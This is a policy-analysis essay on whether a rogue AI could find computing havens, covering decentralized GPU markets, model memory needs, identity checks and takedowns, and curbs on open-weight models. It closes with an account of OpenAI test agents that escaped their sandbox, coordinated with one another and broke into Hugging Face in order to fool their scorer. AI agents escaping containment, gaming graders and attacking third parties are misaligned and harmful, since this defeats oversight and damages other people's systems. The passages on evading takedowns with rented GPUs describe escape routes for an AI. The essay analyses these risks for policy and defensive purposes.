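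Large data centers also need financing. In Southeast Asia, 84% of capacity belongs to companies that build data centers for others to use, and Garcia Herrero finds that these companies rely mainly on bank loans. Since 2023, they have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks share. The known lenders include European banks, with 19% of the total, and Chinese banks, with 12%. A bank worried about losing its money can stop a project without knowing anything about the tenant's AI model. A large site also needs a power connection, so its owners can't easily conceal it.

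The United States could use the licenses that foreign data centers need for new chips to spread identity checks. For example, it could make checks on every customer a condition of licenses for Malaysian data centers, instead of asking Malaysia to pass a law. This approach would reach clouds in many countries without waiting for an international agreement, but it would leave their governments with little say.

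But this pressure depends on the threat of withholding future chips. Egan and Heim observed that nobody can take back a chip after exporting it or control how its owner uses it. Losing future deliveries would badly hurt a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but would barely affect one that plans to run its current chips until they fail. Old chips would be good enough for a rogue AI that runs a small model.

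China could eventually supply clouds that don't need American chips. Its best alternatives, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, according to Garcia Herrero, and Chinese AI developers want all they can get. The shortage makes a large haven built on Chinese chips unlikely for now, though slower chips can still run a small model. The American rule could also be temporary. A trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027, and China can use its control of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, to bargain for looser controls.

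The pressure is weakest on the smallest suppliers. Someone with a dozen second-hand B300s doesn't need a bank loan or Nvidia's approval, and can easily rent them to strangers through peer-to-peer markets.

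## Could decentralized GPU markets host what regulated clouds refuse?

Decentralized GPU markets let renters hire graphics cards from many independent owners. Akash, io.net, Aethir, Render and Salad are among the best known. In theory, no single company can turn a customer away from such a market, which would make it an obvious place for a rogue AI to go if it fails a cloud company's identity check.

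### How a rental works

Akash rents out GPUs by auction. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a renter posts a description of the job to a blockchain, listing the program to run, the memory and GPU it needs, and the highest price the renter will pay. This opens an order for about five minutes, and GPU owners bid on it. When the renter accepts a bid, the two sides have a lease, and the program runs on that owner's machine.

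The renter and the machine's owner don't have to trust each other with the money, because software holds the renter's deposit in escrow and releases it to the owner gradually as the job runs. If the deposit runs out, the owner may end the lease. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* explains that any unspent balance goes back to the renter if the owner's machine drops offline. Independent auditors also check owners' hardware and publish signed statements about it.

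The renter has to trust the machine's owner, who can switch it off at any time and, on an ordinary server, read whatever is in its memory. A rogue AI would probably need the secret key to its cryptocurrency on that machine, so a dishonest owner could steal the funds. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory to prevent this, though the owner can still switch the machine off. Marino and Juels describe a blockchain network that already runs AI agents on such hardware.

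io.net groups idle GPUs into clusters and takes a fee from each rental, according to DEXTools' *What Is io.net?*, a promotional guide. Render began by producing 3D graphics for artists and later added AI work (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). Salad rents out idle gaming PCs. Aethir lets investors back GPUs with its own cryptocurrency token. In *Aethir*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that the service is more useful for cloud gaming than for AI, and that buyers have to fill in a form before they can purchase GPU time, so access is not fully open.

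Software can already rent machines on a decentralized GPU market without human help. *Q1 2026 Report*, a company publication by Javed, describes an agent that won third place at an Akash hackathon in February 2026. The agent checked every 30 seconds whether a set of programs was still running. If one had failed and the agent was more than 70% confident in its diagnosis, it closed the lease, accepted a bid for a new one and waited for the replacement to start. The programs were harmless, but a rogue AI would need much the same skill to survive takedowns.

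### Advertised and available GPUs

The totals these markets advertise can be very different from what a renter can get. GPU.net's homepage offered 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they got an error message when they tried to book the site's fastest H100 and H200 chips. They eventually got one slower H100 and a machine with two L40S chips, a less powerful data-center model.

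Akash did worse. Nanos, Nishball and Patel could not get an H100 or H200 there, and gave up after waiting a few hours for a bid on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card (*Akash Network*). They concluded that the market was "basically not ready for any workloads". On Clore, whose suppliers are hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners, they had trouble even opening an account (*Clore*).

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rates all of these markets, and Salad, as "Underperforming". That rating alone is weak evidence, because Hetzner and OVHcloud, two large conventional hosting companies, received it too. The failed bookings are more informative, but each was a single attempt made around November 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* reports that the firm is retesting every provider.

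Akash's usage data also suggest a small market. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes a report by the research firm Messari, which counted an average of 58 active providers and 334 available GPUs in the first quarter of 2026. Renters were using 84 of those GPUs, or 25%, although the summary gives the rate as 33.7%. The numbers of available and rented GPUs had both fallen by more than half since the previous quarter. *Akash Network AKT*, a post on a personal blog, cites Akash's own count of 249 GPUs for June 23, with 119 in use.

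The company's own figures for 2025 are more favorable. In *2025 Year in Review*, Javed claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and a steady 60% utilization rate. Messari's percentages imply about 790 GPUs in the last quarter of that year, which is not far from Javed's total, but only about 200 in use.

The anonymous review site CoinClear reports that io.net's GPU counts in 2024 were significantly overstated, with many listed machines duplicated, faked or not working. An anonymous site is a poor source, but the complaint fits what happened on GPU.net.

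By these figures, Akash had about 250 idle GPUs in early 2026 and 130 in June. If each could hold one copy of a rogue AI, the market would have had room for fewer copies than the smallest haven in the earlier worked example, which could hold 300. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest commercial data centers, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Even if all 334 of Akash's GPUs had been H100s, they would have equaled about 0.1% of that site's capacity.

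### How many owners might join

The number of listed GPUs may be far below the number that owners would supply if the pay were good. The best evidence comes from Pearl, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for doing the kind of arithmetic AI models use. New mining software for it came out in May 2026. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates that Pearl's network reached the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and used 112 megawatts of electricity. That is about a third of the 350 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis.

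Most of this hardware was modest. Basu's figures imply that one "GPU-equivalent" is a fairly slow gaming card, so the number of physical cards was probably well below 320,000. Of 8,012 machines he sampled from one group of miners, only 3.6% performed like an H100 or better.

It was not all new supply, because some miners rented their GPUs. On Vast.ai, a rental site with about 2,000 budget machines, the share in use rose from 57% to 94%, so the number of idle machines would have fallen from about 860 to 120. Prices there rose by 38%. Data-center GPU prices also rose by about 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes only the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl.

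The Pearl boom suggests that a rogue AI with enough money could quickly attract far more hardware than Akash or Vast.ai had listed. But a surge of other customers can also fill a small haven within weeks and raise the rent for everyone in it. Mining needs little memory and can stop at any moment without losing much, so many of the machines used for it would make poor hosts for an AI.

An AI might try to pay for rented GPUs by mining cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels mention that Alibaba researchers found an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining could make sense on a stolen machine, but the margins are thin on a rented one because new miners join until the profit is gone. Basu calculated that an RTX 3090, an older gaming card, would lose about 1% at the token price in June. His eight-hour test on several rented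 3090s did much worse, earning less than $1 while costing about $5.70 in rent.

### What one machine can run

The main limit on running a model is memory, because the hardware has to hold the model's weights:

memory for weights (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, and the standard H100 has 80 GB.

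The table applies the formula to three open-weight models: Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues; Covenant-72B, a model from March 2026; and DeepSeek V3, a much larger one from late 2024. A 2026 model with the same number of parameters would need the same memory.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
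| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One RTX 4090 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | Two RTX 4090s or one H100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | At least five H100s |

So a good gaming card is enough for the smallest of these models, while the largest needs a server full of data-center chips, which are scarce on peer-to-peer markets. Basu found only ten offers of H100s on Vast.ai on May 31, 2026, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090.

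The small model is also affordable. Basu's median price for an RTX 4090 was $0.94 an hour, or $158 a week, close to the $168 a week that Qu and colleagues' figures imply for running a cheap model. One card can also serve several agents, because they can share one set of weights. A haven could therefore support more agents than its GPU count suggests, though each would run more slowly.

A renter could split a large model across several home machines, each holding some of its layers. This is slow for a single agent because every word fragment has to pass through all the machines in turn. If a model were split into seven parts and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, one fragment would take at least a third of a second, and a 1,000-fragment answer would take about six minutes.

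Separate copies of a small model don't have this problem. Each copy needs a fast connection only to download the weights, which takes under four minutes for a compressed Qwen3.6-27B at 500 megabits per second. After that, it sends and receives mostly text.

### Training over the internet

Training is much harder to decentralize. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that each chip works on a different portion of the data, and the chips have to combine what they have learned, which happens multiple times per second in a normal data center. Epoch AI calculated that, for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, machines on typical home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about eight days to exchange one complete update. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 updates needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

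Researchers have found ways to send far less data. Each participant can train alone for many steps, then send a heavily compressed summary of the changes. The resulting model is somewhat worse, and the effect grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates from this trend that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a centralized one.

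*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone who could supply at least eight B200s (high-end data-center chips) could take part, and about 17 contributors were active at a time. They alternated 20 minutes of training with an average of 70 seconds of exchanging updates until the model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). It performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text.

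Ordinary graphics cards can contribute too, on a smaller scale. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have. The run used about an eighteenth of the computing that Covenant-72B did, by the usual estimate of parameters multiplied by training tokens.

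Both projects had some central control. Covenant's contributors exchanged their updates through storage rented from one American company, Cloudflare. At Pluralis, a single program admitted every new machine, and the company hosted the services that saved and monitored the model.

Both runs were tiny by commercial standards. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the most powerful decentralized training network was about 300 times smaller than a leading data center, and that the largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. Epoch AI thought they could grow another 30- to 3,000-fold, but did not expect them to catch up this decade.

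This matters mostly for rules on training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that centralized computing is attractive for governments to regulate because it is easy to detect and a few companies own most of it. A rogue AI that already has working weights doesn't need to train a new model, so slow links protect the public from it much less.

A rogue AI might, however, try to improve the weights it has. Reinforcement learning, a common method, has the model attempt many tasks and then strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate copies can make with little communication. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Scattered hardware is therefore better suited to improving a small model than to creating a large one.

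### Who runs a decentralized market?

A market can record its leases on a blockchain and still depend on a company. Governments would easily find someone to contact about Akash Network, for example. Its press release *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* quotes the chief operating officer of Overclock Labs, the firm behind Akash. In October 2025, The Block reported that Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, planned to move the whole market to another blockchain.

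People can still change Akash's programs, whereas nobody could alter Tornado Cash's. Akash's token holders approved a major upgrade with 99.7% of the vote in March 2026, and the new payment rules took effect ten days after the vote closed. They could presumably also add an identity check or block an address. A court might still struggle to decide which voters a law should bind.

Payments are another weak point. Akash Network's April 2026 proposal *Console Split* reports that credit-card users account for over 85% of spending on the market's main website. Card companies know who their customers are and can cut off a merchant. Akash's token trades on large exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, which already have to obey sanctions.

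Cutting off card payments would not directly stop a rogue AI that pays in cryptocurrency, but it would hurt the GPU owners. They have little reason to stay if the business becomes risky, and few data centers would break a law for what it earns them. Akash's total lease revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $253,250, or about $1,450 a month for each provider.

Courts can also reach most suppliers. Akash Network's *Core Concepts* defines a provider as "a data center offering compute resources". The two machines that the SemiAnalysis reviewers rented through GPU.net were in commercial data centers in Montreal and Melbourne, and belonged to companies that rent out GPUs under their own names. In such cases, the decentralized market is selling access to conventional clouds, and identity rules in Canada or Australia could apply to the company that owns the machine.

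Decentralized GPU markets differ in how much information they collect about customers. Some require a form or a card payment, while others require little more than a funded cryptocurrency wallet. If a market doesn't collect names, the owner of the machine usually doesn't have them either. A law requiring whoever supplies the computing to identify the customer would then apply to owners who can't do so, and they would have to stop renting to strangers or use a market that does the checks for them.

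### Does this make identity checks unenforceable?

Qu and colleagues make the strongest case that decentralized GPU markets could host what regulated clouds refuse. They describe an agent that rents several machines at once and replaces any that disappear. Refusing it service in one place achieves little, and a small open-weight model can run on a gaming card. Payment standards designed for AI agents are also making it easier for software to buy services without a bank account.

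This argument is persuasive that a few copies could find somewhere to run. It is less persuasive that many could, because the markets with usable data had only hundreds of idle machines, or that the copies could stay for long. Akash had 43,540 new leases in the first quarter of 2026 but only 583 active at a time, so the average lease lasted about 29 hours. Many of those renters probably only needed to run a short job, but home machines also come and go regardless of what renters want. Contributors' machines left the Pluralis run 607 times in 40 days, or about 15 times a day.

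Each departure has the same effect as a takedown but requires no official action. An agent could recover if it kept a backup elsewhere and had enough money for the next deposit. It would still lose time and income with every move, and frequent moves would give it more chances to make a mistake.

Customers on Akash can be anonymous, but their orders are public and signed, and the blockchain records their leases. Investigators who identified one of the AI's addresses could look up its other rentals and ask the owners of those machines to shut them down, without learning who, if anyone, was behind the address. They could also list their own GPUs and wait for the AI to rent one. A careful AI would use a new address for each lease, as Garantex did with its wallets, and investigators would then have to recognize it by its behavior or the source of its money.

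Decentralized markets weaken identity checks, which try to keep a rogue AI out, much more than takedowns, which remove it after it has arrived. In the earlier worked example, a takedown rate of 6% a day shrinks the havens' population. If a rogue AI had occupied every GPU in use on Akash in June, that rate would have meant removing about seven copies a day from some 60 providers, most of them businesses with an address. A few officials could probably handle that many takedowns.

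Taking down a rogue AI would become harder if the GPU supply moved into people's homes, as Akash is trying to make happen. In early 2026 it began signing up individual owners of RTX 4090s and similar cards. Javed presents this as protection against attacks on data centers, since machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if one in the Middle East were hit. The same design would protect an unwanted program from a court order in any one country. If home supply ever reached the 320,000 GPU-equivalents that Pearl attracted, and a rogue AI ran one copy on each of 1% of them, a daily takedown rate of 6% would mean finding and stopping 192 copies a day, each in a different home. Nobody could do that by writing to the owners one at a time, so the authorities would need the market's own software to block the AI's leases.

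## Can a country restrict open-weight models that are published and hosted abroad?

A rogue AI has to keep paying for computing, but it needs to obtain a model's weights only once. If a developer has already published those weights, a government can't cut off access to them the way it can close an exchange or a data center.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. As Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It could do this because the weights were on servers it controlled. The same month, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If Beijing had ordered Z.ai to withdraw it a week later, the company could have deleted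 its own files, but the copies other people had downloaded would still have worked.

A developer's safeguards aren't reliable after publication either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get around them by training the model further or wording requests cleverly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

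### Four acts a rule could forbid

A government could forbid publishing a model's weights, distributing copies, running the model for customers, or using it inside a business. People who disagree about whether a ban would work often have different acts in mind.

A developer doesn't have to obey a foreign country's law on publication, though the United States has claimed some power over models made elsewhere. In January 2025, it issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls also covered some weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology. Open-weight models have so far avoided such licensing because, as Tech Policy Press notes, nobody can contain them after publication.

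That is a good reason not to license a file that is already public, but it doesn't apply to a file that hasn't been released. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026, it promised to release the weights on July 27. For about ten days, the Chinese government had the authority to stop the release, while the US government could only make threats.

A country that restrains its own developers may gain only a delay. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

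Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model. Anyone with a copy could then upload it to a foreign repository, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or share it directly with other users. Even a very large model is easy to store and download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take about 1,400 gigabytes if compressed to 4 bits each. They would fit on a 2-terabyte drive and take about six hours to download at 500 megabits per second.

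**Running a service.** Kimi K3 is much harder to run than to store. At the same compression, it would need at least 18 H100s just to hold its weights, which is far beyond most private users and many businesses. These users depend on companies that run the model for them, and a government can regulate the companies on its own territory. But customers can get around such rules by sending their requests over the internet to a host abroad.

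American developers try to keep users in China off their services, but Chinese AI companies have found ways around these limits. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations," that bypass the restrictions. Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically when one route closed. They extracted billions of tokens this way and used them to train their own models, a technique called distillation. American customers could use similar middlemen to reach a forbidden Chinese host, though a hospital or a bank might not want to send its data through them.

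A foreign host makes the least difference when a country restricts the use of a model inside a business, because the business is in the country, with assets to fine and employees who can report it. It is harder to find out which model the business uses. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, so a business that bought Composer 2 might not have realized it was using a Chinese model.

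| Forbidden act | Who has to obey | What a foreign host changes | Effect on a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer | The developer may be out of reach | Large, but only before publication |
| Distributing copies | Repositories such as Hugging Face | The same file is available elsewhere | Slight, and none if it already has a copy |
| Running a service | Cloud companies and other hosts | Customers can send requests abroad | Closes one route to models too large for it to run itself |
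| Using it in a business | The business | Very little | Almost none |

The restrictions that are easiest to enforce are therefore the least useful against a rogue AI. A ban on business use would affect companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but not an agent running a copied model on a rented GPU. Most of the agents that Air and colleagues tested copied weights directly between machines, without using a repository.

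Larger models are somewhat harder for a rogue AI to run. Renting the 59 gaming cards needed to hold a compressed Kimi K3 would cost about $9,300 a week at Basu's median price, compared with $158 for the single card that can hold Qwen3.6-27B. Many agents could share one copy of the large model, but a rogue AI would first need the money and fast connections to set it up.

### The American debate of 2026

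American officials spent much of 2026 discussing how to limit Chinese open-weight models. They worried mainly about theft, hacking and economic dependence rather than rogue AI, but the debate shows which restrictions a government is willing to adopt.

Kimi K3 made the question urgent. Two independent testers ranked it among the three best models in the world, and American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper. On July 20, the news site Axios described the measures that the Trump administration had considered, which *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes:

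- In 2025, the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a license before exporting to a listed company.
- Security agencies considered advisories warning businesses about Chinese models.
- A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if the systems were later compromised.
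- Commerce officials drafted rules against Chinese open models under the department's powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would harm innovation had stopped these efforts, but several had since left. The administration now reportedly preferred procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and publicity about security flaws. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

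Zhipu's experience casts doubt on the summary's further claim that an Entity List designation would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 but has since published GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face, an American company, used without difficulty. The list restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, so a designation might deprive Moonshot of chips for its next model, but it would not by itself stop anyone from using the weights Moonshot has already published.

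Making hosts liable could have a much larger effect. Senator Tom Cotton argued in a letter reported by Semafor that developers may hide backdoors in open-weight models and that audits give only limited assurance. If so, no careful host could guarantee a Chinese model's security, and an order requiring a guarantee would come close to banning commercial hosting of Chinese models. Customers with enough hardware might then run the models themselves, and no outside company could watch for misuse.

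The threats escalated after the Axios report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Uren thought some designations seemed certain. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

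By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, although designations had been expected, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but its recommendations were about protecting American models from copying. A bill that advanced in Congress that month would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

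The Trump administration was considering making companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, according to a Reuters report of November 18, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear how much support the plan had.

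Two days later, the House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and an American open-weight program to compete with Chinese models.

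The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telecom carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison supports acting early, but it may exaggerate the cost of acting late. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work, but it doesn't require physically removing equipment.

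### Could a rule on companies work while downloads continue?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, says that barring companies from hosting or using a model would work even if people could still download it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution seems to disagree. In a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, he calls it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models because their weights are freely available online.

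Chan and Mollick are mostly discussing different acts. Chan is right that a ban can't remove the weights from the internet, but Mollick's argument doesn't depend on removing them. Chan also suggested that the government could bar its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, which is a limited version of the rule Mollick has in mind.

What happened to Tornado Cash supports Mollick's view. Most people stopped using the mixer once websites and other middlemen withdrew, although its programs kept running. Businesses that use AI have even more reason to obey, since they are easier to identify than the mixer's users. Airbnb told Reuters that it ran its few Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. A company this cautious would probably switch models rather than use a forbidden host abroad.

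Disclosure alone would put less pressure on companies. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to ignore security in favor of lower costs, "as always." A public list of users might even reassure other companies by showing how many well-known firms trust Chinese models.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. This is a narrower claim than Mollick's, because export controls apply to what leaves a country, and an American company that downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since foreign developers need them to train the next model and foreign hosts need them to run it. Chip controls do much less to restrict a small model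 that is already public and runs on a gaming card.

The Harvard Law Review blog calls it unsettled whether a company hosting an AI model "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. If it does, Washington could use export law to stop an American cloud company from running GLM-5.2 for a foreign customer. That law would still not cover a Malaysian company serving an American one, so Washington would need different powers for that case.

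Chan also warned that a ban could raise free speech issues under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The objection is probably strongest against a ban on publishing or sharing weights. A condition in a government contract should be easier to defend because the government is choosing what it pays for.

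### What bans on DeepSeek can tell us

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek, but mostly its app, which sends users' conversations to servers in China. DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, can run on a server anywhere, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that within months Microsoft and Meta were hosting it themselves.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April. Some American government departments banned DeepSeek, but private companies could still use it. Members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act the same year. According to MeriTalk, the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using models like DeepSeek's without special approval.

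There seems to be no reliable public measurement of how much these bans reduced the use of DeepSeek, or of how many people switched to copies hosted elsewhere. But if the aim was to keep personal data out of China, the bans would have worked even if every user had switched from the app to a copy of R1 on an American server, because those users would no longer have been sending data to DeepSeek.

Banning the app does nothing about harm from the model's abilities. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had lifted its suspension of the app by then, but even a permanent suspension would not have prevented the attacker from running the model on another server.

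### What a ban might cost

Opponents argue that restrictions would let foreign firms take over the market. Just Security argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, many governments, universities and start-ups would adopt Chinese models, because they can't afford to build their own or depend entirely on expensive closed ones. It adds that Chinese progress would probably not slow. This is a persuasive objection to a rule that binds only American developers. It is weaker against a ban on using Chinese models in America, which would give American developers more customers at home.

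Such a ban could still hurt the American companies that rely on Chinese models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggested the administration might hesitate for fear of harming start-ups. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Those laboratories have an obvious interest in a ban, just as Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

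Chinese commentators argue that restrictions would be futile for a different reason. In Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, the analyst Ma Jihua says that restrictions on Chinese models are unlikely to be enforceable. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, adds that China's AI development does not depend entirely on American computing. They may be right that a ban would not slow China, but a ban on using Chinese models in American power stations could still succeed, because its purpose would be to keep out possible backdoors.

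An article in Lawfare rejects the idea that the United States can't risk regulating AI at home because China will not. A writer in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says rules on reducing risk should still apply to them. Such rules could, for example, require a developer to test a model and limit its dangerous abilities before publishing it. But a foreign developer could ignore this requirement unless its own government enforced it or the developer wanted access to the regulating country's market.

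The most concrete evidence that a ban would hurt defenders comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the July breach by OpenAI's agents. The company first tried several leading closed models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but their safeguards blocked the work because it required showing them real attack commands. Yacine Jernite, a Hugging Face executive quoted in *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), said the safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking."

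Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so no credentials or attack data had to leave its systems. The model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company used the results to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face, this took hours instead of the usual days.

If a ban on Chinese models had been in force, the investigation would probably have been slower, and the delay could have been dangerous. A government could reduce such delays by exempting security work from the ban, or by persuading American developers to give trusted defenders access to models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programs that give selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models. But a defender who needs help during an attack can't wait for approval, and would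 still have to send sensitive data to an outside company to use a closed model. An equally capable American open-weight model would solve both problems, which is a good reason to build one before banning Chinese models.

### How long will China remain a haven?

Restrictions on Chinese models would be much easier to enforce if Beijing wanted them too. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance these goals. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and doubts that the Chinese government will be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

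If foreign governments barred their businesses from using Chinese models, this might also reduce publication indirectly. Z.ai's product director has said that the company has to be open for now so that people will use its models. Under such a ban, developers would gain less from publishing, although they would still have customers in countries without one.

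## Did futility arguments block restrictions after the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No earlier incident had tested so directly how a government responds when AI systems escape control. Some American senators warned that slowing down would only help China, and by early December the US government's main response was a set of voluntary promises. There is only weak evidence that futility arguments blocked anything stronger.

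### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was given software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He said roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

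Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, perhaps because they counted several experiments. They found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data anyway, but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

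OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online through a flaw in an internal store of software packages, then found Hugging Face users' exposed login credentials. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20 and disclosed the incident the next day.

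### Why the agents didn't need a haven

The agents were outside OpenAI's control for days, but they never supported themselves. They had no revenue and ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and the number of copies depended on the test schedule. Wijk and colleagues report that activity against Hugging Face had dropped by the morning of July 12, partly because many test runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators they had identified.

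OpenAI could also shut the agents down on its own. By July 23 it had stopped work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked away the weights, apart from one little-used version that it found six days later. Nobody could single-handedly shut down a rogue AI running on machines in several countries.

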